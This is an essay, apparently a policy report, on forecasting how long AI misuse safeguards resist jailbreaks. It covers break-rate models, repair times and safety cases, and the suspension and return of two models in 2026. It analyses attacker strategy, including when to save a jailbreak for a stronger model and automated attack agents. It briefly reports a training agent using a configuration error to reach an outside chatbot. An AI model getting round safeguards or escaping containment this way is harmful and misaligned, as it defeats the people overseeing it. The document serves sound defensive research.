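Most arguments about how fast attacks improve can't be settled, because the people involved haven't agreed on what would count as being right. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, an article from a forecasting company, explains that a forecast is only as good as the clarity of every element of its question. It criticises AI-written questions about a war because some would have resolved only long after the fighting ended. A question about a safeguard needs the following elements:

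- **A fixed target.** The question names one version of the model together with its classifiers and settings, and someone keeps a working copy. Otherwise an upgrade could make a correct forecast about attacks look wrong.
- **A budget.** It limits the money, requests and accounts the attacker may use, and lists the permitted tools. Soon after the 2023 deadline in Steinhardt's forecasts, a model that could run programs scored 84.3% on the mathematics benchmark, far above the official 69.6%. People asked whether such results counted. The rule against calculators stood in a comment below one version of the question.
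- **A judge.** Anthropic points out that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so the question has to specify its own. The judge also needs testing. On CIFAR-10, the attack changes about 10% of the images so much that people no longer agree with the official label. A classifier as good as a person would therefore score only about 90%, and a forecaster who expected 95% would have predicted the impossible.
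- **A date.** The 50.3% result in mathematics appeared on the very day the 2022 forecasts closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecasters' 12.7% would have looked too high. Asking about several dates makes a forecast less vulnerable to this kind of luck.
- **A scoring rule.** Forecasters should know beforehand how they will lose or gain points, and the rule should reward them for stating what they really believe.

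The Brier score is one such rule. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 24% chance that the time needed for an attack will reach one hour within two years gets a penalty of 0.58 if it does and 0.06 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the true chance is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

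A complete question might read, "On 1 July 2027, will an automated attacker with $1,000 of computing and at most 10,000 requests obtain answers to at least six of eight undisclosed questions from the model and classifiers that a given company was running on 1 December 2026?" Two named experts would grade the answers against those of a model without safeguards, using a scale published in advance. The company could announce the result without revealing the attack.

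A forecaster could get one such question right by luck. Asking it for every combination of five budgets, four dates and three safeguards would give 60 results, though they would be related, since a single discovery could change many of them at once. Software might do some of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes varied forecasting questions and later determines the answers. Earlier automated systems relied on regularly published data such as weather reports and stock prices. Safeguards have no such data yet, so somebody would first have to repeat the same attack tests on a schedule and publish both the failures and the successes.

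## How long does a safeguard stay useful?

A safeguard stops being useful as soon as attackers can either break it with few resources or get the same help from another model without an effective safeguard. If a classifier would hold for three years, but a freely downloadable model will give the same answers in six months, the classifier delays misuse by only six months.

A safeguard can also be useless from the start. Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so blocking it in Fable 5 kept nothing from attackers.

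Whether an attack is practical depends on how much time and money the attacker will spend. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a novice who works alone and has less than $30,000. They estimate how long such a person would be willing to spend on causing large-scale harm, and compare this with the time the safeguards add. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. A falling price would therefore be a sign that the safeguard's useful life is ending.

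### Frozen safeguards

The break rate of a frozen safeguard is the chance per month that somebody breaks it, given that it has held until then. If this rate, *r*, stays constant, the chance that the safeguard still holds after *t* months is *e*^(−*rt*). Its half-life, the time by which there is a 50% chance that somebody has broken it, is ln 2 / *r*. A break rate of 5.8% a month gives a half-life of 12 months.

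The rate will rise if attacks get cheaper. Suppose it doubles each time the cost to break halves, which happens every *D* months. If the safeguard would have a half-life of *h* at its initial break rate, its actual half-life is

*D* × log₂(1 + *h* × ln 2 / *D*)

With *h* at 12 months and *D* at eight months, the half-life is 8.2 months. It falls to 5.4 months if agents make attack research three times as fast, and to 2.8 months if they make it ten times as fast. In this illustration, making research ten times as fast cuts the half-life only to about a third, because the break rate starts at the same level and takes time to climb.

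Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can keep using the original copy, so later improvements to its safeguards don't hinder them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the developer can no longer detect misuse, control who has access or withdraw the model.

In recent tests, such safeguards caused little delay. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US government's centre for AI standards, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

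Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Users can't switch this protection off, but they may be able to teach the model the missing material by training it further. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the data worked well for protein models with public weights, but that the protection might not survive further training.

### Breaks and repairs

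A maintained safeguard alternates between periods when it holds and periods when a working jailbreak exists. Let *B* be the average time from a repair to the next break, and *R* the remediation time. Each cycle lasts *R* + *B*, and the safeguard is open for *R* of it, so the share of time it is open is

*R* / (*R* + *B*)

This share depends only on the ratio of the two times. If agents make attackers ten times as fast, the operator can keep the share unchanged by repairing ten times as fast.

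| Time from repair to next break | Remediation time | Share of time open | Openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 days | 8% | 6 |
| 6 days | 5 days | 45% | 33 |
| 6 days | 12 hours | 8% | 56 |

The danger can differ even when a safeguard is open for the same share of the time, because fast repair protects better against long projects than against single requests. An attacker who needs the model's help for several days in a row gets much less from 12-hour openings than from five-day ones. But someone who needs a single answer gets 56 opportunities a year from the shorter openings instead of six.

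The formula also assumes that nobody finds a new weakness while another is open. If several groups together find a new one every six days on average, even while earlier ones are still open, the repair periods can overlap. If each repair takes five days, the safeguard is then open 1 − *e*^(−5/6), or 57%, of the time instead of 45%.

Remediation time starts when the jailbreak first works, which may be long before the operator hears of it. If an attacker secretly uses a jailbreak for 60 days and the operator then needs five days to repair the safeguard, *R* is 65 days. If the next break always comes 60 days after a repair, the safeguard is open 52% of the time. Operators can't easily measure this delay. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had got past ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reached the entire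 chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the weakness. Readers can't tell from such a report whether somebody else had found the weakness earlier and kept quiet.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. They assume larger corrections take a month, a figure they call an arbitrary stand-in. Eighteen days after suspending Fable 5, Anthropic announced a new classifier for it. If a model instead stayed online during 18-day repairs, and each repair held for 60 days before the next break, its safeguard would be broken 23% of the time. Anthropic has since promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

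A developer who needs a month to react has to start at least a month before the cost of breaking the safeguard falls below the acceptable minimum. If that cost halves every eight months when humans do the research, and agents make research ten times as fast, it falls by a factor of 2.4 in a month. The developer then has to start while the cost is still at least 2.4 times the minimum. That margin would not be enough if a single discovery cut the cost tenfold.

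Defenders can repair a safeguard well with very few examples of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about a thousand similar attacks for each kind, and the researchers used them to retrain a classifier that screens incoming messages. The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% for the same kinds of jailbreak and by 93.6% for variants the classifier hadn't seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

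A 93.6% reduction leaves about one-fifteenth of the original success rate, so an attacker who modifies a repaired jailbreak may need about 15 times as many tries. The researchers chose the variants in advance, and an attacker who studied the repaired classifier would probably do better, as adaptive attackers did against most published defences. Many repairs may therefore make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it.

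### How long software flaws and detectors last

There are few good data on how long jailbreaks last. Peng and colleagues mention one of the best defences of 2024, which was publicly broken within hours of release. Researchers have studied software flaws for longer, especially zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, analysed more than 200 zero-day software vulnerabilities in 2017. A quarter became public within 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) gives an average lifetime of 6.9 years and a 5.7% chance per year that somebody else finds the same flaw.

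A constant break rate describes these lifetimes quite well. With an average of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of the flaws become public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 years, and three-quarters within 9.6 years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that indicated whether its life would be long or short. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) warns that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws.

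Flaws that attackers use seem to become public sooner. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, and a typical attack lasted 312 days. That is about an eighth of the 6.9-year average. However, the studies used different collections of flaws, and the 312 days exclude any time the attackers held a flaw before using it.

Stockpiled flaws also stop being usable over time, which makes a stockpile expensive to maintain. RAND estimated that one programme would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The same study found that makers of mobile phone software issue minor updates every 20 days on average, while makers of industrial control systems issue them every 178 days.

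Jailbreaks of closed models probably stay usable for much less time than these flaws. Makers of ordinary software often can't see an attack, and many of their customers install updates late. The operator of a closed model has neither problem and may replace the whole model within months.

A detector can become less effective even if nobody deliberately attacks it. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

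Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. The detector labeled new messages itself and learned from those labels, without further human help. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This self-training worked as well as retraining with human labels for every message.

These results probably make detectors look more durable than they would be against capable attackers. The researchers studied jailbreaks written by people and assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector. For much of the data, they also simulated which jailbreaks people used each day, based on votes on a website, so there the detector only had to keep up with changes in which jailbreaks were popular. Piet and colleagues warn that a detector can't learn from its own labels if an entirely new kind of attack appears, because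 it will label those attacks harmless. AI agents that invent new kinds of attack could make this happen more often.

### Saving a jailbreak for later

When an attacker uses a jailbreak, the operator may notice it and fix the weakness it exploits. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may therefore save a strong jailbreak for a more capable AI system. It uses a simple model to compare the risk of losing the jailbreak with the benefit of waiting.

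Suppose a saved jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months and AI capability doubles every *τ* (tau) months. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value for the attacker, so if the jailbreak is worth $100 today, it will be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Compared with using it today, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

The power of 2 is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the expression in brackets is the increase in its value if it does. To find the best delay, we set the derivative of this formula's logarithm to zero, which gives 1/(*τ* + Δ) = ln 2 / *h*. The best delay is therefore

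Δ = *h* / ln 2 − *τ*

or zero if the result is negative. The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, METR's figure for how quickly the length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling. The half-lives in this table are assumptions.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value compared with use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | almost 100% | 1.0 |
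| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Waiting helps only if the half-life is longer than *τ* × ln 2, or about three months. Above that, each extra month of half-life adds 1.44 months to the best delay.

The doubling time matters less and is better supported by evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, since late 2024, the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months. Using 4.7 months instead of 4.3 shortens the best delay by less than two weeks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and faster progress would make waiting more attractive.

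The value of a jailbreak may not grow in equal steps. If it doubled each time capability did, an attacker would gain by waiting indefinitely whenever *h* was longer than *τ*. An attacker would gain nothing by waiting if models were already good enough for the intended crime. Better models may also make jailbreaks more valuable by losing less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that jailbreaks cut the test performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 30–40% on average, but that of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0–25%, depending on the test.

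A saved jailbreak also has to work on a model that doesn't exist yet. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on 12 models and found that only 4.7% worked at least nine times in ten on every model. A prompt that worked reliably on one model was more likely to work on another if both came from the same base model, the version that developers start from when they add refusals and other behaviour. A saved prompt may therefore fail suddenly when a developer moves to a new base model. An attacker is probably better off saving a general method that can be adapted to each new model than a fixed prompt.

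The formula assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak either now or later, but an attacker may be able to do both. With a half-life of 12 months, waiting is worth 1.9 times as much as immediate use. If we set the value of immediate use at 1, and using the jailbreak today has a chance *b* of exposing it, the attacker gains 1 and loses 1.9 × *b* in expected later value. Saving the jailbreak is better only if *b* is above 53%. An attacker who expects a few careful uses to go unnoticed would therefore start at once and keep using the jailbreak later.

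Impatience also shortens the delay. Criminals may need money soon, fear arrest or worry that a rival will act first. If these concerns halve the value of an attack for every 12 months it is delayed, and the jailbreak's own half-life is also 12 months, the combined half-life is six months and the best delay falls from 13 months to 4.4.

The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups keep a stockpile of jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence that anyone does. It adds that groups with strong hacking skills may not have started attacking models yet, because today's models aren't useful enough to them. Either would make safeguards look stronger than they are. The best attacks might then appear together soon after a much more capable model is released, and a break rate measured on earlier models would be too low.

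A developer's own tests avoid part of this problem, because neither paid testers nor the people running systems such as Anvil have a reason to save an attack. Automation could also make hoarding less attractive. If agents quickly rediscover saved jailbreaks, and developers use agents to find and fix weaknesses, the half-life of a saved jailbreak may drop below three months. A strategic attacker would then use it immediately. Developers would see more attacks, and some of the increase would come from existing stockpiles rather than faster research.

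### The adaptation buffer

Even a safeguard that nobody breaks stops being useful once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this usually happens. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Authorities can track a few enormous clusters, but they would have to watch ever more people and machines to keep a dangerous ability from everyone.

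*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems. It urged society to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway. The adaptation buffer is the time available for that preparation once defenders foresee a dangerous capability.

Toner suggests using this time to help power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure improve their computer security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of weights. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because preparation can begin earlier. If a developer recognises a capability three months before releasing a model, and open models catch up six months after the release, defenders have nine months to prepare.

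AISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, using 70 short tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the leading open models can.

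These figures apply only to hacking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it didn't tune its tests to them. The open models also cost less to run. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The lag can also grow when closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3 appeared in July and beat GLM-5.2, but it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It took full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts,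 which UK AISI and CAISI take as a sign that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks without human direction.

A short lag limits how much a developer gains from a stronger safeguard. Suppose an open model without effective safeguards will match a closed one in six months. If the closed model's safeguard has a constant break rate and a half-life of two months, its useful life averages 2.5 months. With a half-life of 12 months, the average is 5.1 months, and doubling the half-life to 24 months raises it only to 5.5. A safeguard that never broke would be useful for six months.

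The buffer can also end even if no one releases a new model. Users keep improving the software around models, such as the tools an agent can use and how it divides up a task. In one set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that better software let a model reach the same success rate while processing about 13% as much text. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

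## What should deployment policy do with such a forecast?

A forecast of attack strength matters only if it affects when a developer releases a model, who may use it, or how long it stays available. In June 2026, after a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the US government and Anthropic had to settle such questions in under three weeks, without an agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was.

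### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but access to Mythos 5 was restricted because it has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

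On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Stan (2026) writes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this seems to have been the first time Washington forced a commercial AI product offline.

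The letter gave no details of the security concern. It followed the report by Amazon researchers, whose findings other models could reproduce. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* explains that the report convinced officials that jailbreaks of the model's more dangerous abilities would soon follow. The order was therefore based on a forecast of attacks, but the government published no probability or date for them.

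Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today, and that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It had tried to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch whatever got through. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, leading developers could not release any new models. Such a rule would in effect require safeguards that nobody can bypass. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

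On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

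The repair caused false alarms for users. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. According to CyberScoop, some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

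### Grading a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes adding up scores for four factors: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the jailbreak can be weaponised and how easily it can be discovered. Assessors may then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they may not lower it.

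A jailbreak's rating can change over time because it depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

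AI agents could raise a technique's severity rating without making the technique more harmful. On the draft scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work. That score should rise if an agent could find the technique overnight. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a description of the tools attackers had at the time.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use. Ferreira (2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. A common scale would have given Anthropic and the government a basis for their argument in June. But the Forum's system rates jailbreaks that people have already found, and a release decision also depends on how hard the next one will be to find.

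### From a test to a release decision

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds for AI misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. A control case is an argument that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low for a model that could otherwise give such help, so only this kind depends on a forecast of attacks on safeguards.

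Clymer and colleagues describe an example control case. Testers attack the safeguards and record how much effort a successful attack takes. The developer uses this figure to model how many people would make that effort and how much extra harm they would cause, then compares the result with a threshold. Testing continues after release so that the developer finds out early if attacks start to take less effort.

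Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices a year attempt some serious crime, and that 1% would succeed without AI and 3% with an unprotected model. The model would then add two successful crimes a year. If the developer tolerates at most 0.2 extra crimes a year, the safeguards can let through no more than 10% of the novices. Suppose also that the share of novices willing to spend *h* hours on a jailbreak is *e*^(−*h*/100), which means they give up after 100 hours on average. This share falls to 10% at about 230 hours, so the safeguards must take at least that long to break. A safeguard that takes 430 hours would let through only 1.4% of the novices, which is within the developer's limit.

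The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which nobody has measured. If they give up after 200 hours on average instead of 100, the minimum rises to about 460 hours and the same safeguard fails. A reviewer can see from the safety case which assumption to question, though the uncertainty remains.

### A minimum cost instead of zero jailbreaks

A release rule could require that breaking a safeguard cost more than the attackers of concern can spend. This is easier to meet than a rule that allows no jailbreaks, and it gives developers a better incentive to test. If no jailbreaks are allowed, a developer who pays for more testing is more likely to find one and lose permission to release, whereas under a cost rule the same testing makes the cost estimate more precise.

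However, testers have to spend a lot to show that an attack is expensive. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical novice has up to $30,000. FAR.AI's search supports an estimated attack cost of more than $14,000 for the two strongest models it tested, which isn't enough to show that such a novice would fail. To prove a higher minimum cost, testers would have to search longer or use better methods.

A developer could also meet the minimum by blocking a large share of legitimate work, so the rule needs a limit on false alarms. And a rule for one company does little if its competitors' models are just as capable and easier to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore proposes a common minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It lists attacks that every leading model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use. Governments could make the standard a condition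 for buying AI systems, though passing would show only that a model resists known kinds of attack.

### Expiry dates and repeated tests

A safety case written today describes today's attacks. If the cost of breaking a frozen safeguard halves every *T* months at the human pace of research, and agents make that research *s* times as fast, a developer can calculate when the case should expire. Let *M* be the current cost divided by the minimum acceptable cost. The case remains valid for

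(*T* / *s*) × log₂ *M* − reaction time

The developer needs the reaction time to strengthen the safeguard or restrict the model before the cost drops below the minimum. The table again uses illustrative values, with *T* equal to eight months and a reaction time of one month.

| Current cost relative to the minimum | *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (430 hours against 230) | 6 months | 6 weeks | no time |
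| 10 times | 26 months | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| 100 times | 52 months | 17 months | 4 months |

If agents speed up attack research tenfold, the safeguard in the example is too weak to release even though it passes today's test. The cost of breaking it would fall to the minimum after 22 days, before the developer could react. A developer who doesn't know the speed-up should therefore keep a large margin or test again soon.

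Frequent tests would also help measure the speed-up. If the first two show the cost falling slowly, the developer can wait longer before the next. The tests can be short, since Anthropic's reduced set of Anvil sessions takes only three hours.

An expiry date set in advance can't account for a sudden discovery. A method that cut the resources needed for an attack by a factor of ten would use up a tenfold margin in a day. A safety case should therefore also lapse after certain events, such as the publication of a new kind of attack or the release of a much stronger open-weight model.

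Customers build products on a model and can't easily replace it, so if every expired case led to a shutdown like the one in June, testers would be under heavy pressure to renew cases. A milder consequence would be more credible. When a case expires, the operator could set the classifier to block more kinds of requests, or limit the riskiest abilities to approved users, until new tests justify lifting the restrictions.

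### Automated attacks as a minimum test

Anvil and GPT-Red have already broken safeguards that people struggled to break, so testing with people alone no longer shows what a capable attacker could do. A regulator could require every developer to report how its model withstands an attack agent with a stated budget. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses an internal automated attack system to recheck its most advanced models before release.

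If each developer builds its own attack agent, nobody can compare the results, and a developer could pass by using a weak one. A shared agent would solve this, but it would be dangerous if someone stole it, and developers might train their models to resist that agent alone. Government testers could keep such an agent secret and update it. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models and their safeguards when a new model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security. A similar arrangement would be especially useful for small companies that can't afford their own version of Anvil.

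Automated tests shouldn't replace human testers, whose attacks have been more varied. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its test attacks from public competitions. In its November 2026 results, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded on the first attempt 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures allow a quick comparison of models, but the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to what an agent could achieve with thousands.

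### Repair deadlines

The share of time a safeguard is open to attack depends on how quickly its operator repairs it, so a policy could limit the repair time. Developers currently set their own deadlines. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that they listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

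Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. That would be far too long for a jailbreak that attackers already use. If somebody finds a new jailbreak 60 days after each repair, and each repair takes 90 days, the safeguard has a known jailbreak 60% of the time. Deadlines could depend on severity, from hours for the worst jailbreaks to weeks for minor ones.

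Stopping a model can take much longer than noticing a problem, as one incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. This was a containment failure rather than a jailbreak, but the response involved similar steps. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. By November, OpenAI had a system that alerts security staff and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. When staff order a halt themselves, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

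Short deadlines encourage crude repairs. The easiest way to block a jailbreak is to block everything that resembles it, including legitimate requests. Some weaknesses can't be repaired quickly at all. A better policy would set the deadline for limiting the danger, perhaps by sending affected requests to a weaker model, and allow more time for a precise repair.

### Bounties and publication

Operators can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and bounties pay outsiders to report them. According to Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, including bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic has also opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports from security researchers.

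Now that agents can find jailbreaks, bounties should reward new strategies rather than the number of successful attacks. Anvil beat the best human submission in nearly all of Anthropic's biology comparisons, so another variation on a known jailbreak is worth little to a developer. A new strategy is worth much more because the developer's own agents may never try it. Bounties could also pay a small amount for detailed records of failed attempts, which would improve estimates of the cost to break.

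A bounty is unlikely to persuade a criminal to report a jailbreak if they gain more by saving it for a better model. It works mainly on people who would rather report a jailbreak than misuse it but who won't do the work unpaid. They may also want to publish their findings, which raises the question of how much detail to disclose and when.

The case for keeping attack methods secret has become stronger in one respect, because attack agents rely heavily on published methods and every new publication gives them more to combine. But secrecy may delay attackers less than it used to, because agents can rediscover methods themselves. Defensive agents also learn from published research, and publication helps outside researchers put pressure on a company that ignores their reports.

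Researchers can publish an attack's results separately from its method. They could release the budget, the success rate and the number of failed attempts immediately, since forecasters need these figures and attackers gain little from them. They could withhold the method until the operator has repaired the weakness or a deadline has passed. Researchers have a stronger reason to keep the method private for models with public weights, because no repair will reach every copy. FAR.AI published examples of jailbreaks from its tests but held some attacks back.

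### Access and model weights

Developers can also limit access to a small group of approved users at first and widen it as evidence accumulates, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers stronger abilities to approved cyber defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and to life scientists through Rosalind.

Identity checks make each account harder to replace. An attacker who expects to use up 28 accounts, as in the earlier example, would need 28 real or stolen identities. The checks won't stop someone who steals an approved user's account, or an approved user who becomes an attacker.

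They also keep out legitimate users, especially those in small organisations or in countries the developer knows less well. The June order went further and restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to a user's intentions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check users' nationality.

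Monitoring reduces privacy. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts its business with them. In September, it introduced a system for companies that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining data (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This may reassure a bank or a hospital, but investigators who discover a new jailbreak would have fewer old conversations to search.

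A limited release also provides realistic test cases. OpenAI took a small set of sessions from internal use in which a model had pursued actions its users didn't want, and replayed them with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity.

None of these controls remains once a developer has published a model's weights. A safety case for such a release can't have an expiry date, because nobody can withdraw the model. It should therefore be an inability case, which has to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after attackers remove its safeguards and train it further. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train them to a high level of ability in areas such as biology or hacking. It also asked outside experts to review its methods.

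Publishing weights lets more people study, adapt and defend AI systems, and keeping them private achieves little if an open model can already do the same things. An example framework by METR (2025) takes this into account by applying its rules for protecting weights from theft only to models that are at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish weights once comparable ones are available. But if every developer went slightly beyond the current best open model, those small steps would add up.

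### Rules and commitments in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, and another before the public can. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that outsiders test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, and that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it couldn't yet meet its own safety standards.

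OpenAI is still developing its approach to safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models at each new level of ability behave less predictably than an aircraft or a power plant. The guidelines cover training rather than jailbreaks, but the same difficulty applies to safeguards.

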